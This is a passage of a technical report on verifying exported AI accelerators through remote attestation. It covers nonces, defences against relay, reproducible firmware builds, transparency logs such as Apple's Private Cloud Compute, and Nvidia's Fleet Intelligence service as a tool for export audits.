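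One version of the design uses a clock, and the other uses the verifier's nonces as dates. Suppose the device stores Monday's nonce during Monday's check. If nothing changes before Tuesday's check, Tuesday's report still contains Monday's nonce. If something has changed, the hardware replaces it with Tuesday's. This version requires the device to confirm that each request comes from the real verifier, since an impostor could otherwise choose the stored value.

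De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon proved both versions secure under assumptions that exclude physical attacks on the hardware. They built both versions for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, so a GPU maker would have to adapt them.

Both versions also update the record at every reset. A simpler boot counter, which goes up by one whenever the chip starts and never goes down, would be enough to expose the owner in the daily example. If Monday's signed report showed a count of 41, Tuesday's would show 43, so the regulator would know that the GPU had restarted twice, but not what it ran in between. Honest owners also restart GPUs for maintenance, so the regulator would have to compare the count with a maintenance log or ask for a new attestation after every restart.

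Another option is to keep a session open. After a successful attestation, the chip and the verifier agree on a temporary key, which the chip keeps only in its working memory and uses to authenticate short, regular messages. A reset erases the key and ends the session, so the chip must attest again to start a new one.

Nvidia's confidential mode already links a session to attestation in this way, but the session stays inside the server. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. A regulator would need a similar session that reached the regulator's own verifier.

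### Reports from another machine

A nonce does not prevent a relay, because the other machine can sign the new nonce too. If the regulator needs a report from a particular GPU, it can look up that GPU's identity in its register and reject reports from any other.

The register does not help the regulator find out which server the GPU is connected to or which program is using it. The GPU's location is a separate question, which timed challenges can help answer.

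To show which program is at the other end of a connection, the attested software can create a key pair for that connection and have the chip sign a hash of the public key. The signature from the first section then becomes

signature = Sign(attestation key, *n* ‖ *h* ‖ hash of the connection's public key)

Another machine could forward this report but could not take over the connection, because it would lack the matching private key.

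Patidar and colleagues add a cruder check to their cryptographic ones. After a server first passes attestation, their system ties its virtual machine to the server's IP address. If the address changes, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the provider must request a new one. This makes it harder to copy a virtual machine to another site, but a regulator could not treat it as proof of location, since the owner can redirect network traffic.

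### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

A regulator that relies on the driver's readings of GPU activity needs the processor's report as well as the GPU's, because the GPU does not measure the driver. The regulator also needs to know that this driver controls this GPU.

Without that link, an owner could combine a processor report from one server with a GPU report from another. Both reports would be genuine and could include the same nonce. The verifier would know that an approved driver and an approved GPU existed, but not whether the driver's readings came from that GPU.

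Patidar and colleagues avoid this by placing one report inside the other:

1. The GPUs produce signed reports in response to a request from software in the virtual machine.
2. The software combines these reports with details of the server and puts them in a field of the processor's report that is reserved for the user's data.
3. The processor signs the whole package, including the validator's nonce.
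4. Intel's verification service checks the processor's signature and returns a signed token.
5. Manifold Labs' own server checks the token, the measurements of the virtual machine and the GPU reports. The machine can receive work only if all of them pass.

*C8s* (2026), a design for managing confidential virtual machines across many servers, also puts the GPU's evidence in a combined report and checks it alongside the processor's measurement. It treats the processor as the trust anchor for a GPU in confidential mode.

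The processor will sign whatever the software puts in the user-data field, so nesting the reports is not enough by itself. The verifier also has to recognise the software from its measurement and know that that software accepts reports only from GPUs attached to its own server. This makes the processor's key critical, because an owner who could forge the processor's report could pair a genuine GPU report with false claims about the driver.

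### PRA-TLS: checking the program outside the protected area

The same problem can arise within a single processor. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a small area called an enclave, which an ordinary application uses to do protected work. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) note in *PRA-TLS* that attestation covers the enclave but usually not the application. A tampered application could send false inputs to a genuine enclave, which would still pass attestation. A regulator would face this problem if it used an enclave to calculate a chip's activity from readings that the owner's software supplied.

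PRA-TLS extends RA-TLS, an existing protocol that adds attestation to TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. It introduces a background program, the attester daemon, which measures the application. The daemon has its own enclave and uses the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The messages go in this order:

1. The application's enclave opens a connection to the verifier and receives a nonce.
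2. The enclave sends the nonce to the daemon through the application, which the design does not trust.
3. The daemon has the TPM sign the nonce and the measurements from startup. It also hashes the application's code and combines the result with the nonce. Finally, its own enclave encrypts the nonce with a key that depends on the processor. All of this goes back through the application.
4. The application's enclave derives its own key, encrypts the nonce and compares the two results. If they match, it puts the evidence in a certificate and sends it to the verifier.
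5. The verifier checks the TPM's signature and compares the startup measurements and the application's hash with its reference values.

The fourth step defends against relays. The two enclaves derive the same key only if they run on the same machine and the same developer signed both. If the application had obtained its evidence from a daemon on another machine, the encrypted nonces would differ.

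Sasaki and colleagues tested the protocol with Tamarin, a program that analyses every possible sequence of messages in a mathematical model. The attacker in the model can intercept, alter and repeat messages but cannot break the cryptography. The analysis showed that old, altered, forged or relayed evidence would not pass. Sasaki and colleagues did not model the details of TLS or the attestation of the enclave itself, for which they rely on earlier work.

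A connection took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, about 470 times as long as the 2.758 milliseconds for ordinary TLS. Part of the difference comes from creating a new certificate, which the ordinary test did not include. This delay might be unacceptable for a web service, but it would hardly matter to a regulator checking once an hour, because 1.3 seconds is less than 0.04 per cent of an hour.

PRA-TLS would help against an owner who could only change software. If the owner modified the operating system's kernel before startup, the TPM's measurements would change and the verifier would notice. But the design assumes that nobody can compromise the kernel or the daemon once they are running. It also assumes that nobody will physically move the TPM to another machine. An export regulator could not safely make these assumptions about someone who owns the server. The prototype doesn't cover GPUs,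 so it would need a further link to the accelerator.

### TEE Anchor: checking who holds the machine

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that a machine in a guarded data centre is safer than one an attacker can physically access, but that ordinary attestation cannot distinguish them. An attacker could therefore run a customer's program on their own machine and claim that the machine is in a trusted cloud company's data centre.

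The company first registers each machine:

1. An administrator checks the processor maker's certificate or a report from the processor, and reads the processor's unique identifier from it.
2. The company issues a certificate containing that identifier, under its own root key.
3. It publishes the certificate and the chain leading to its root.

When a customer later wants to use a machine, the verifier carries out these steps:

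1. It performs the usual attestation and stops if that fails.
2. It takes the processor's identifier from the evidence it has just checked.
3. It checks the company's certificate and, if it wishes, the company's list of revoked certificates.
4. It accepts the machine only if the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the evidence.

A match shows that the company has vouched for that particular processor. A report from a different machine would contain a different identifier. Sakurai argues that this holds even if an attacker has stolen the other machine's attestation key, because the processor maker's certificate ties the key to that machine. A stolen key would therefore let someone impersonate only the machine it came from.

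The extra check added only about 5.2 milliseconds to attestation with Intel's TDX and 5.5 milliseconds with SGX, and registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. The prototype also supports AMD processors and Arm designs, although Sakurai emulated the Arm hardware because no production version was available. The prototype does not cover GPUs, but an exporter could issue similar certificates for the identities that Nvidia gives its chips.

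The design is much less useful when the organisation holding the machine is the suspect. Sakurai excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its own security. If a cloud company abroad ran TEE Anchor, the regulator would learn that the company claimed the machine as its own, but not whether the company had tampered with it or given someone else access.

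The regulator could ask the exporter or an independent inspector to issue the certificates instead. This would create a signed version of the export register, and the issuer could revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip's manufacturer. But the certificate would remain valid if the owner moved the chip to another building, so somebody would still have to discover the move.

Other schemes address slightly different problems. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements also let an owner vouch for machines, but only those with Intel processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links a confidential virtual machine to its physical host by combining the processor's evidence with a TPM's. Sakurai cites a figure of about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM to produce a signed report.

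The Proof of Cloud Alliance's model is closer to what a regulator needs. As Sakurai describes it, several independent organisations keep a shared registry that links processors to physical locations. They may send members to see a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio beacons, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with TEE Anchor, but the expense may be worthwhile for a regulator because the evidence comes from somebody other than the owner.

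### What physical possession changes

In 2025, university researchers recovered attestation keys from server processors they had physical access to. Intel responded in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In a separate statement on related research, Intel says its memory encryption offers only limited protection against attackers with physical access. It advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

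This is reasonable advice for a cloud customer, who can choose a company with guards, locked server rooms and a reputation to lose. But those guards work for the chips' owner, so they offer little protection to an export regulator that suspects the owner.

The defences against replay and relay would not help either once an owner had the processor's key. The owner could use it to sign a new nonce, a false measurement or a connection key of their choice. The link between processor and GPU would also fail, because it depends on the processor's signature. The GPU's report might remain sound, since it uses a separate key and Intel's announcement is about processors. In that case, the regulator could still learn the GPU's identity and firmware, but could not trust what the processor reported about the driver or the program.

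The manufacturer could revoke a compromised chip's certificate, but only after someone discovers the compromise. An owner who extracts a key has a strong incentive to hide the extraction and continue sending valid reports. If a weakness affected a whole generation of processors, revoking all of them would also penalise the honest owners.

Physical inspection is therefore necessary if a regulator wants to rule out this kind of forgery. Inspectors could choose machines at random, compare their serial numbers with the register, and look for signs that someone had opened them. They would not have to examine every machine. If an owner had tampered with 100 of 10,000 servers, an inspection of 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one:

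1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise tampering and that the owner cannot repair or hide the affected servers before the inspectors arrive. Seals and tamper-evident enclosures would make tampering easier to recognise, which is why CNAS paired them with occasional visits in its 2024 proposal. Unannounced visits would give the owner less time to repair or hide servers, but a foreign data centre would have to agree to admit the inspectors.

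## Knowing what the correct firmware is: Apple's public log and Nvidia's reference files

Even a fresh report from the right chip shows only that the chip runs firmware its manufacturer released, not what that firmware does. Suppose the firmware is meant to count a GPU's arithmetic operations, but a programming error stops the counter during certain kinds of work. Every GPU with that firmware would pass attestation and underreport its computation. The result would be the same if Nvidia had added the fault deliberately, or had signed a special version for one customer and issued a reference value for it.

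To rule this out, someone other than the manufacturer has to examine the firmware, and the regulator has to know that the chip runs that same version. Apple has gone furthest towards this in a commercial service, although its aim was to reassure iPhone users.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The server has to read a request in order to answer it. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical introduction to the system, the company promises that nobody but the user can get at the data, including Apple's own staff. It backs the promise with the following procedure:

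1. Apple builds a software image for its servers and enters the measurements of all the code in a transparency log, a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect any later change or deletion.
2. It publishes the image so that researchers can examine it.
3. Before a user's device sends a request, the servers attest to the device what software they run.
4. The device compares the attested measurements with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching entry can read it, and sends nothing to the others.

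Apple could still install altered software on a server, but users' devices would refuse to send that server any data unless Apple added the altered version to the public log, where researchers could find it. In export control, the regulator's verifier would take the place of the user's device and fail any GPU whose firmware had not been logged.

Apple also gives researchers tools to check the log, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws, and the release of some source code, the form of a program that people write and read, under a restrictive licence. The released code includes the program on the user's device that decides whether to trust a server. For most of the system, researchers have only the binary, the finished machine code. They can work out what a binary does, but this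 takes much longer than reading source code, and they are more likely to miss something.

Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a phone may accept a version for most of that time before outsiders can inspect it. The log would preserve the evidence of any misconduct, but a training run could start and finish within 90 days, so a regulator might learn of the misconduct too late. A regulator that adopted Apple's model should therefore require that reviewers see new firmware before it goes into service.

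Software in the log can still have serious flaws. In 2026 an outside researcher used Apple's tools to find a vulnerability that undermined PCC's privacy guarantees, and received $150,000 for it, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The log could not have prevented the flaw, but publishing the software gave an outsider the chance to find it.

### How a log proves its contents

If a log were just a long list, every phone would have to download all of it to check one entry. Most transparency logs avoid this with a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

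root = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*))

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the verifier *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*). The verifier computes *c* from the entry itself, hashes it together with *d*, and then hashes H(*a* ‖ *b*) together with the result. If this gives the root, the entry is in the log. This is an inclusion proof.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. With hashes of 32 bytes, the proof for a log of about one million entries takes up

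20 × 32 = 640 bytes

whereas a list of all the hashes would take up about 34 megabytes.

The verifier also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log since its last visit, which takes a consistency proof. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends *s*, the combined hash of the four new entries, and the verifier checks that

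new root = H(old root ‖ *s*)

If the operator had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the old root would be inconsistent with the new log. The calculation is more complicated when the old log's size is not a power of two, but it still needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a log of 2²⁰ entries.

Neither proof exposes an operator who keeps two logs and shows one to the regulator and the other to everyone else, because each log would be consistent with its own past. Users can detect this by comparing the roots they have each received. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove the deception. Independent organisations, known as witnesses, can do this routinely by checking and signing each new root.

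Some logs also accept entries before they include them. Apple's rules for website certificate logs give operators up to 24 hours to include a certificate they have promised to log. Chipmakers release firmware far less often than websites renew certificates, so a firmware log could reasonably require that each entry be included before it is accepted.

### Nvidia's reference files

Nvidia's verifiers download reference files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), a term from the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*. Nvidia creates these files as part of its driver and VBIOS builds, according to its *RIM Introduction*, but it keeps the firmware's source code closed.

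The files are also hard to interpret. Nvidia lists six broad kinds of content that they cover, from fixed hardware settings to the microcode that the driver loads, but entries in the GPU files have generic names such as "Measurement_1". An outsider can therefore see from a failed check which entry differs, but not what has changed on the GPU. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns customers that GPU attestation might fail because of a mismatch at index 9, and adds that Google and Nvidia are working on a fix. A regulator that received the same result from a data centre abroad could not tell from the reference file whether to suspect a known fault or tampering.

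Nvidia's files for network cards are a little more open. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the files for the ConnectX-7, a card that connects servers in a cluster, are available for download along with the firmware images. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* goes through one of these files line by line. The file contains five measurements, of which four are hashes and one is a short number. Nvidia had not documented that number for this card, so the analysis had to use an explanation written for another product.

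Nvidia includes only the measurements that affect the security of the network card. That makes sense for a customer who fears intruders. But if an export licence limited how fast a card could exchange data with other servers, the regulator would want to check that limit even if it didn't affect security.

Nvidia distributes its reference files from its own server. It could replace a file or send different files to different people, and there is no public log that would reveal this. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* tells users who fetch files manually to include a key from their developer account, so Nvidia could distinguish between requesters. Nvidia signs the files, so two conflicting versions would be good evidence against it, but someone would first have to obtain both.

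A regulator could fix this part of the problem without Nvidia's help. The service can list all its files, so the regulator could copy each one as it appeared and put its hash in a public log. The regulator's verifier would then accept only logged files, and Nvidia could no longer secretly change a reference value or issue one for a special version of the firmware. The log still wouldn't show what the firmware does.

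### Nvidia GPUs in Apple's system

The two approaches came together in June 2026, when Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. By November, Apple's most capable cloud model was running on this system, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026).

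Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that users have to trust every component, from the firmware up, and that its transparency guarantees apply to all of them. It promises to publish all binaries. Taken literally, this would include the GPU's firmware, which would greatly help anyone who wants to study it. But Nvidia's announcement does not mention publishing firmware. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes an open-source host stack that Google and Apple built for the project, but a host stack is the software that manages virtual machines on a server and is separate from the GPU's firmware.

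Apple said in June that it would phase in the protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year. The guide should clarify what "all binaries" means. If the phrase covers only the software that Apple and Google control, a regulator will gain little. If Apple also publishes the GPU firmware, independent researchers could study the same version that users' devices accept.

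Apple made two other changes that would suit an export regulator. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. If a register of exported chips were also append-only, nobody could quietly delete the record of a missing GPU. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen or misused key from one vendor would not be enough to forge the evidence.

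### Rebuilding firmware from source

If Nvidia published the source code for its GPU firmware, a regulator would still need evidence that the firmware on the chips came from that code. A reproducible build provides this evidence by letting independent parties compile the same source with the same tools and get exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. If three laboratories each got the hash that a GPU reports, the regulator could be confident that the GPU's firmware came from the published code. The laboratories would also have to trust the compiler, which turns source code into machine code.

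Most software does not build reproducibly without some work. A compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or process files in a different order on another computer, and a single changed byte gives a completely different hash. Developers can keep the dates, folder names and tool versions the same in every build. Outsiders cannot recreate the manufacturer's signature, which is also part of the final file, but they can compare everything else.

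The larger obstacle for GPU firmware is that Nvidia keeps the source and build tools private. Some of the firmware may also belong to other companies, which would have to agree to its release. Nvidia would then need to explain how it derives the values in the reference manifest from a compiled file, since those values also cover settings and hardware state. Even then, a firmware build could not verify the chip's circuits or the code in its read-only memory.

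PCC does not meet this standard either. Apple publishes the source of only some security-critical components, so outsiders cannot rebuild a whole release.

### Open parts that a regulator could use

Several industry projects supply parts of what is missing. One is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. The first full version followed in 2024, and version 2.0 adds signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Caliptra measures the firmware that a chip loads and signs the result. Anyone can read its circuit design and code, so if an accelerator included Caliptra, outsiders could study the component that produces the evidence. Gu and colleagues could not do this on the H100.

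The rest of the accelerator's firmware could remain closed, because Caliptra measures it without revealing it. The manufacturer would still have to vouch that the chip contains the published circuit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with its proposed accelerators, which can enforce agreed rules on their own use. Spreading the enforcement hardware throughout the chip might make it harder to disable, but it would also make outside audits difficult. The paper suggests confining this hardware to separate blocks whose designs the manufacturer can publish.

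The IETF is developing the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a common format for reference values that would let one verifier read files from several manufacturers. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* follows the sixth draft and warns that this may change once the specification is final. The IETF's analysis found in April 2025 that the ConnectX-7 was the only Nvidia product with CoRIM files, while the GPUs used an older format. The ConnectX-7 file also lacked a product identifier where a general-purpose verifier would look for one. For now, a regulator that wanted to check accelerators from several companies would have to write a converter for each.

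CoRIM describes what to expect from a device, and another IETF effort, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), covers how to log such statements. Under SCITT, a company signs a statement about a product and submits it to a transparency service. The service logs the statement without checking whether it is true and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof, which a verifier can check without contacting the log. By late 2025 the working group had submitted its main architecture document for publication. Reviewers and governments could log statements as well as manufacturers, so the same firmware hash could have an entry from Nvidia that identifies the release and another from a laboratory that has examined it.

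In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, launched a scheme for examining firmware called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.). A manufacturer hires an approved security firm, which reviews the firmware in confidence and publishes a short signed report. The report identifies the firmware by its hash and lists any serious flaws that remain. A regulator could require such a report before accepting a new version. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, and the programme is designed to find ordinary security flaws. A regulator would have to ask separately whether, for instance, an activity counter could undercount.

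### The case for closed firmware

Manufacturers have reasons to keep their firmware private. Competitors could learn from it how a chip divides its work or manages its memory. Attackers could search it for flaws and exploit them before customers install a fix. Petrie and Aarne, who want auditable hardware, accept that proprietary designs could make it hard for manufacturers to cooperate.

These are strong reasons not to publish the source, but weaker reasons not to show it to a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. Technology companies already accept outside examination on such terms. Google's Private AI Compute, a service similar to PCC that runs on Google's own accelerators, started with a review by an external auditor. Google called this a first step and promised more transparency later. Apple hired the accounting firm EY to examine its controls over how it sets up PCC servers,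 and EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) restricts who may use the findings. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor, but an export regulator could appoint its own.

Britain's experience with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei shows how such a review can fall short. From 2010, a centre funded by Huawei and overseen by a board that included British officials examined the source code of the company's network equipment. In 2018 the board reported that the centre could not confirm that British networks were running the code it had inspected, because Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same output from the same source code.

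A review of GPU firmware should therefore include a reproducible build. The reviewers could compile the firmware on a computer at Nvidia's offices and take away only the hash. The regulator would compare it with the hashes in the chips' reports, and Nvidia would keep its source code private. In an agreement between rival states, each could send its own reviewers. Nvidia might object that a foreign government could conceal any flaws it found and exploit them later, and a confidentiality agreement would be weak protection against that.

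### Who decides that an old version no longer passes

Firmware that passed review may become unacceptable when someone discovers a flaw in it. The manufacturer can release a fix, but owners may be slow to install it, and a dishonest owner may prefer the flawed version. Several mechanisms can deal with old firmware, and they differ in who controls them.

| Mechanism | Who controls it | What happens to an old version |
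|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Manufacturer | The chip still runs it, because the signature is valid |
| Rollback protection | Manufacturer | The chip refuses to run it |
| Revoked reference file | Manufacturer | The chip runs it but fails attestation |
| Minimum version in the verifier's policy | Whoever runs the verifier | The chip runs it but fails attestation |

Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which a chip stores a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher one. This works even if nobody asks the chip for a report. However, the stored number normally rises only when the owner installs an update, so an owner can keep the old version by never updating. An honest owner may also be unable to go back if the new version is faulty.

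Revoking a reference file can affect more than the flawed version. The signing certificate for the ConnectX-7 files is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039, so a verifier cannot wait for it to expire. The certificate includes the addresses of Nvidia's revocation services, but Nvidia also uses it for the card's other reference files, so revoking it would make good versions fail too. Revoking the certificate would be appropriate if the signing key had leaked, but excessive for one faulty release.

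A minimum version is more precise, and a regulator can set one without asking the manufacturer. Cloud customers already use this method. After AMD disclosed a serious flaw in its processors, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed the lowest safe version of each affected component: 4 for the bootloader, 24 for the confidential-computing firmware and 219 for the microcode. Customers could check the attestation report for those numbers to confirm that Google had installed the fix.

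A regulator would need a separate minimum firmware version for each model of GPU. For one type of confidential-computing setup, Nvidia requires at least VBIOS version 96.00.D9 on the H100, but only 96.00.5E on the H800. The version numbers are hexadecimal, so D9 is higher than 5E. If the regulator applied the H100's minimum to every Hopper GPU, it would reject H800s that met Nvidia's requirement.

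Owners would also need time to update, because they have to test new firmware and restart their GPUs, perhaps in the middle of a training run. A regulator might allow 60 days for a minor flaw, but it should allow much less for one that lets owners falsify reports, because a dishonest owner could falsify them throughout the grace period.

A transparency log complicates withdrawal slightly, because nobody can delete the entry for a flawed version. The log's operator has to add a second entry that withdraws the first. An owner could still present the original receipt, which proves that the version was logged but not that it remains acceptable. The regulator's verifier should therefore look up the version's current status itself.

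The parties may disagree about which versions to withdraw. The manufacturer usually learns of a flaw first, but it may hesitate to make its own customers' machines fail attestation. The exporting government may want a new version that adds restrictions, which the buyer's government would resist. Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip should accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have approved it, and that the approvals required should depend on the type of update. A new restriction might need signatures from any two of the manufacturer, the exporting government and the buyer's government, while the manufacturer could issue an urgent security fix alone.

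The manufacturer could use the exception for urgent fixes to slip in other changes, although reviewers could find them afterwards if every update had to go in the log. Without the exception, any two of the three could block a fix and leave a known flaw in place. A regulator that only sets a minimum version avoids this problem because it can stop accepting reports from older firmware without anyone's approval, though the chip can keep running that firmware.

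## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence: the manufacturer as verifier for export audits

Fleet Intelligence is an Nvidia service that monitors GPUs in customers' data centres. It began as an optional maintenance tool, and Nvidia now intends it for export audits too. Nvidia would then both sell the chips and decide whether they pass the audits, so the service gives an early indication of what happens when a regulator leaves attestation to the manufacturer.

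### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as opt-in software for monitoring power use, temperature and errors across a fleet of GPUs. Nvidia did not mention export controls in the announcement, but it denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

Reuters reported at about the same time that Nvidia could estimate which country a chip was operating in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. TRT World added that Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately but not released it. It was to be an optional update, available first on Blackwell. Making it optional was an obvious weakness if the aim was to stop smuggling, because a smuggler could decline to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* made much the same point.

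Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. It still presented the service as a tool for running a data centre well. Early customers included Lambda and IREN, which rent out GPUs.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It described the service as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still where they were allowed to be.

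The timing was almost certainly deliberate. CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due to answer questions in Congress that week about how the company's advanced chips had ended up in China. Earlier that month, BIS had begun requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped his customers get approval.

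TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how it would check location. TechRadar adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing. Nvidia's statement also does not define "neocloud." The rule might not have covered the shell company in the Malaysian smuggling case, because that company ordered its chips through a reseller and had no real cloud business.

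Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but gives no total to compare this with and no breakdown by country or type of chip. If all the enrolled GPUs belonged to foreign neoclouds, the service would cover about half of a neocloud total of 200,000 GPUs, or about 5 per cent of a total of two million. For comparison, Nvidia says it operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. The companies that enrolled before the announcement did so by choice, and a company with smuggled chips would have been unlikely to volunteer.

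### How a check works

The service depends on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each server. A check proceeds as follows:

1. The operator enrols the server with an access token from Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, enrolment gives the agent the internet addresses of Nvidia's service, including one for nonces.
2. The agent gets a signed report from the GPU.
3. The agent sends the report to NRAS, Nvidia's remote verifier, which compares it with the reference files.
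4. NRAS returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.
5. The operator sees the result on a dashboard, beside other information about the server.

The service runs these checks on demand or at a regular interval. According to Nvidia's *Configuration*, the interval is 24 hours by default, and the operator can shorten it to five minutes or turn attestation off. The operator can also remove a server from the service, after which it sends no more data. These options are sensible in a voluntary maintenance tool, but in an export audit they would let the operator being audited control the schedule. Nvidia or BIS would therefore have to fix the interval and prohibit operators from turning the checks off. Even then, a daily check could miss a temporary firmware change.

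NRAS sends its result directly to Nvidia's service, so the operator can't change a fail to a pass on the way. But the dashboard lets operators download an inventory as a CSV file, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, and they could edit that file before sending it to BIS. BIS should therefore get the results from Nvidia or ask for the signed tokens that NRAS issues.

It is unclear from Nvidia's statement which of these will happen. The statement describes customers verifying their own products, while TechRadar describes Nvidia as doing the verifying. The data may also be gone by the time investigators need it, because Fleet Intelligence keeps it for 365 days by default and customers can change that period. A smuggling investigation can easily take longer than a year, so BIS would need its own copy.

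### What the chip signs and what the server reports

The dashboard combines GPU-signed evidence with host telemetry, which software on the server gathers. The GPU's signature protects the evidence from tampering by the server's owner, but nothing comparable protects the telemetry.

| Information | Source | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the GPU | Attestation certificates | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
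| GPU firmware and settings | Attestation measurements | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Power, temperature and utilisation | Monitoring software on the server | No |
| Errors and condition of the network links | Monitoring software on the server | No |
| Details of the processor, disks and operating system | Monitoring software on the server | No |
| "Compute zone" | The operator | No |
| IP address | Nvidia's servers observe it | No |
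| Location estimate from network delay | Nvidia has not published the method | Unknown, but probably not |

The agent sends new telemetry every minute by default. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the agent reads the GPU's condition through Nvidia's standard monitoring tools. Many of these readings begin as measurements inside the GPU but pass through the driver, the monitoring tools and the agent, all on the operator's machine. Someone who controls that machine could alter the readings before they leave it. Encrypting the connection to Nvidia protects the data only from outsiders, so it does not prevent this.

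Nvidia released the agent's source code so that customers could see what it collects. The agent only reads data and cannot change how the GPU works, which should reassure an operator who worries about remote control. A regulator worries instead that the operator might run a modified copy. The GPU does not measure the agent, so passing attestation does not show that the agent is genuine.

Telemetry can still be useful when nobody has a strong reason to falsify it. If an operator claims that 1,000 GPUs have been in storage for a month but their power readings show heavy use, someone should investigate. But low power readings are poor evidence that GPUs were idle if their owner wanted to hide a training run.

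#### Where location fits

The dashboard groups servers into compute zones, which Nvidia's user guide describes as machines in similar locations, such as the same data centre or country. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the operator supplies the zone when enrolling a server, and a server without one appears as "Unassigned". If someone moved a rack from Malaysia to China, its zone would stay the same until somebody changed it. Tom's Hardware took these zones to mean that the software can detect where the hardware is, but Nvidia's documentation does not support this.

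Estimating location from network delay would be better because the operator could not just type in a location. Nvidia has not confirmed that Fleet Intelligence does this today. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it does, but Nvidia does not explain in its statement how the tool verifies location, and the agent's published list of monitoring components includes none for location. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relayed Reuters' description of a method that timed messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers. The method was supposed to be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation.

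Such an estimate is host telemetry if a program on the server answers the message, because the owner controls that software. The phrase "customers' systems" suggests that this is the case. If the GPU instead signs a fresh nonce and Nvidia times the reply, the resulting limit on distance depends on a key that the owner cannot easily extract. Until Nvidia publishes the method, it seems safest to treat location in Fleet Intelligence as host telemetry, even on Blackwell GPUs with a valid attestation.

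Nvidia could use its site visits to confirm that a particular chip was in a data centre on the day of the visit, which serial numbers on a dashboard could not do. An inspector at the site could choose a GPU, send it a nonce and check its signed reply against the export register. The inspector would also have to make sure that the reply came from the machine in the room.

### Hopper GPUs and confidential-computing mode

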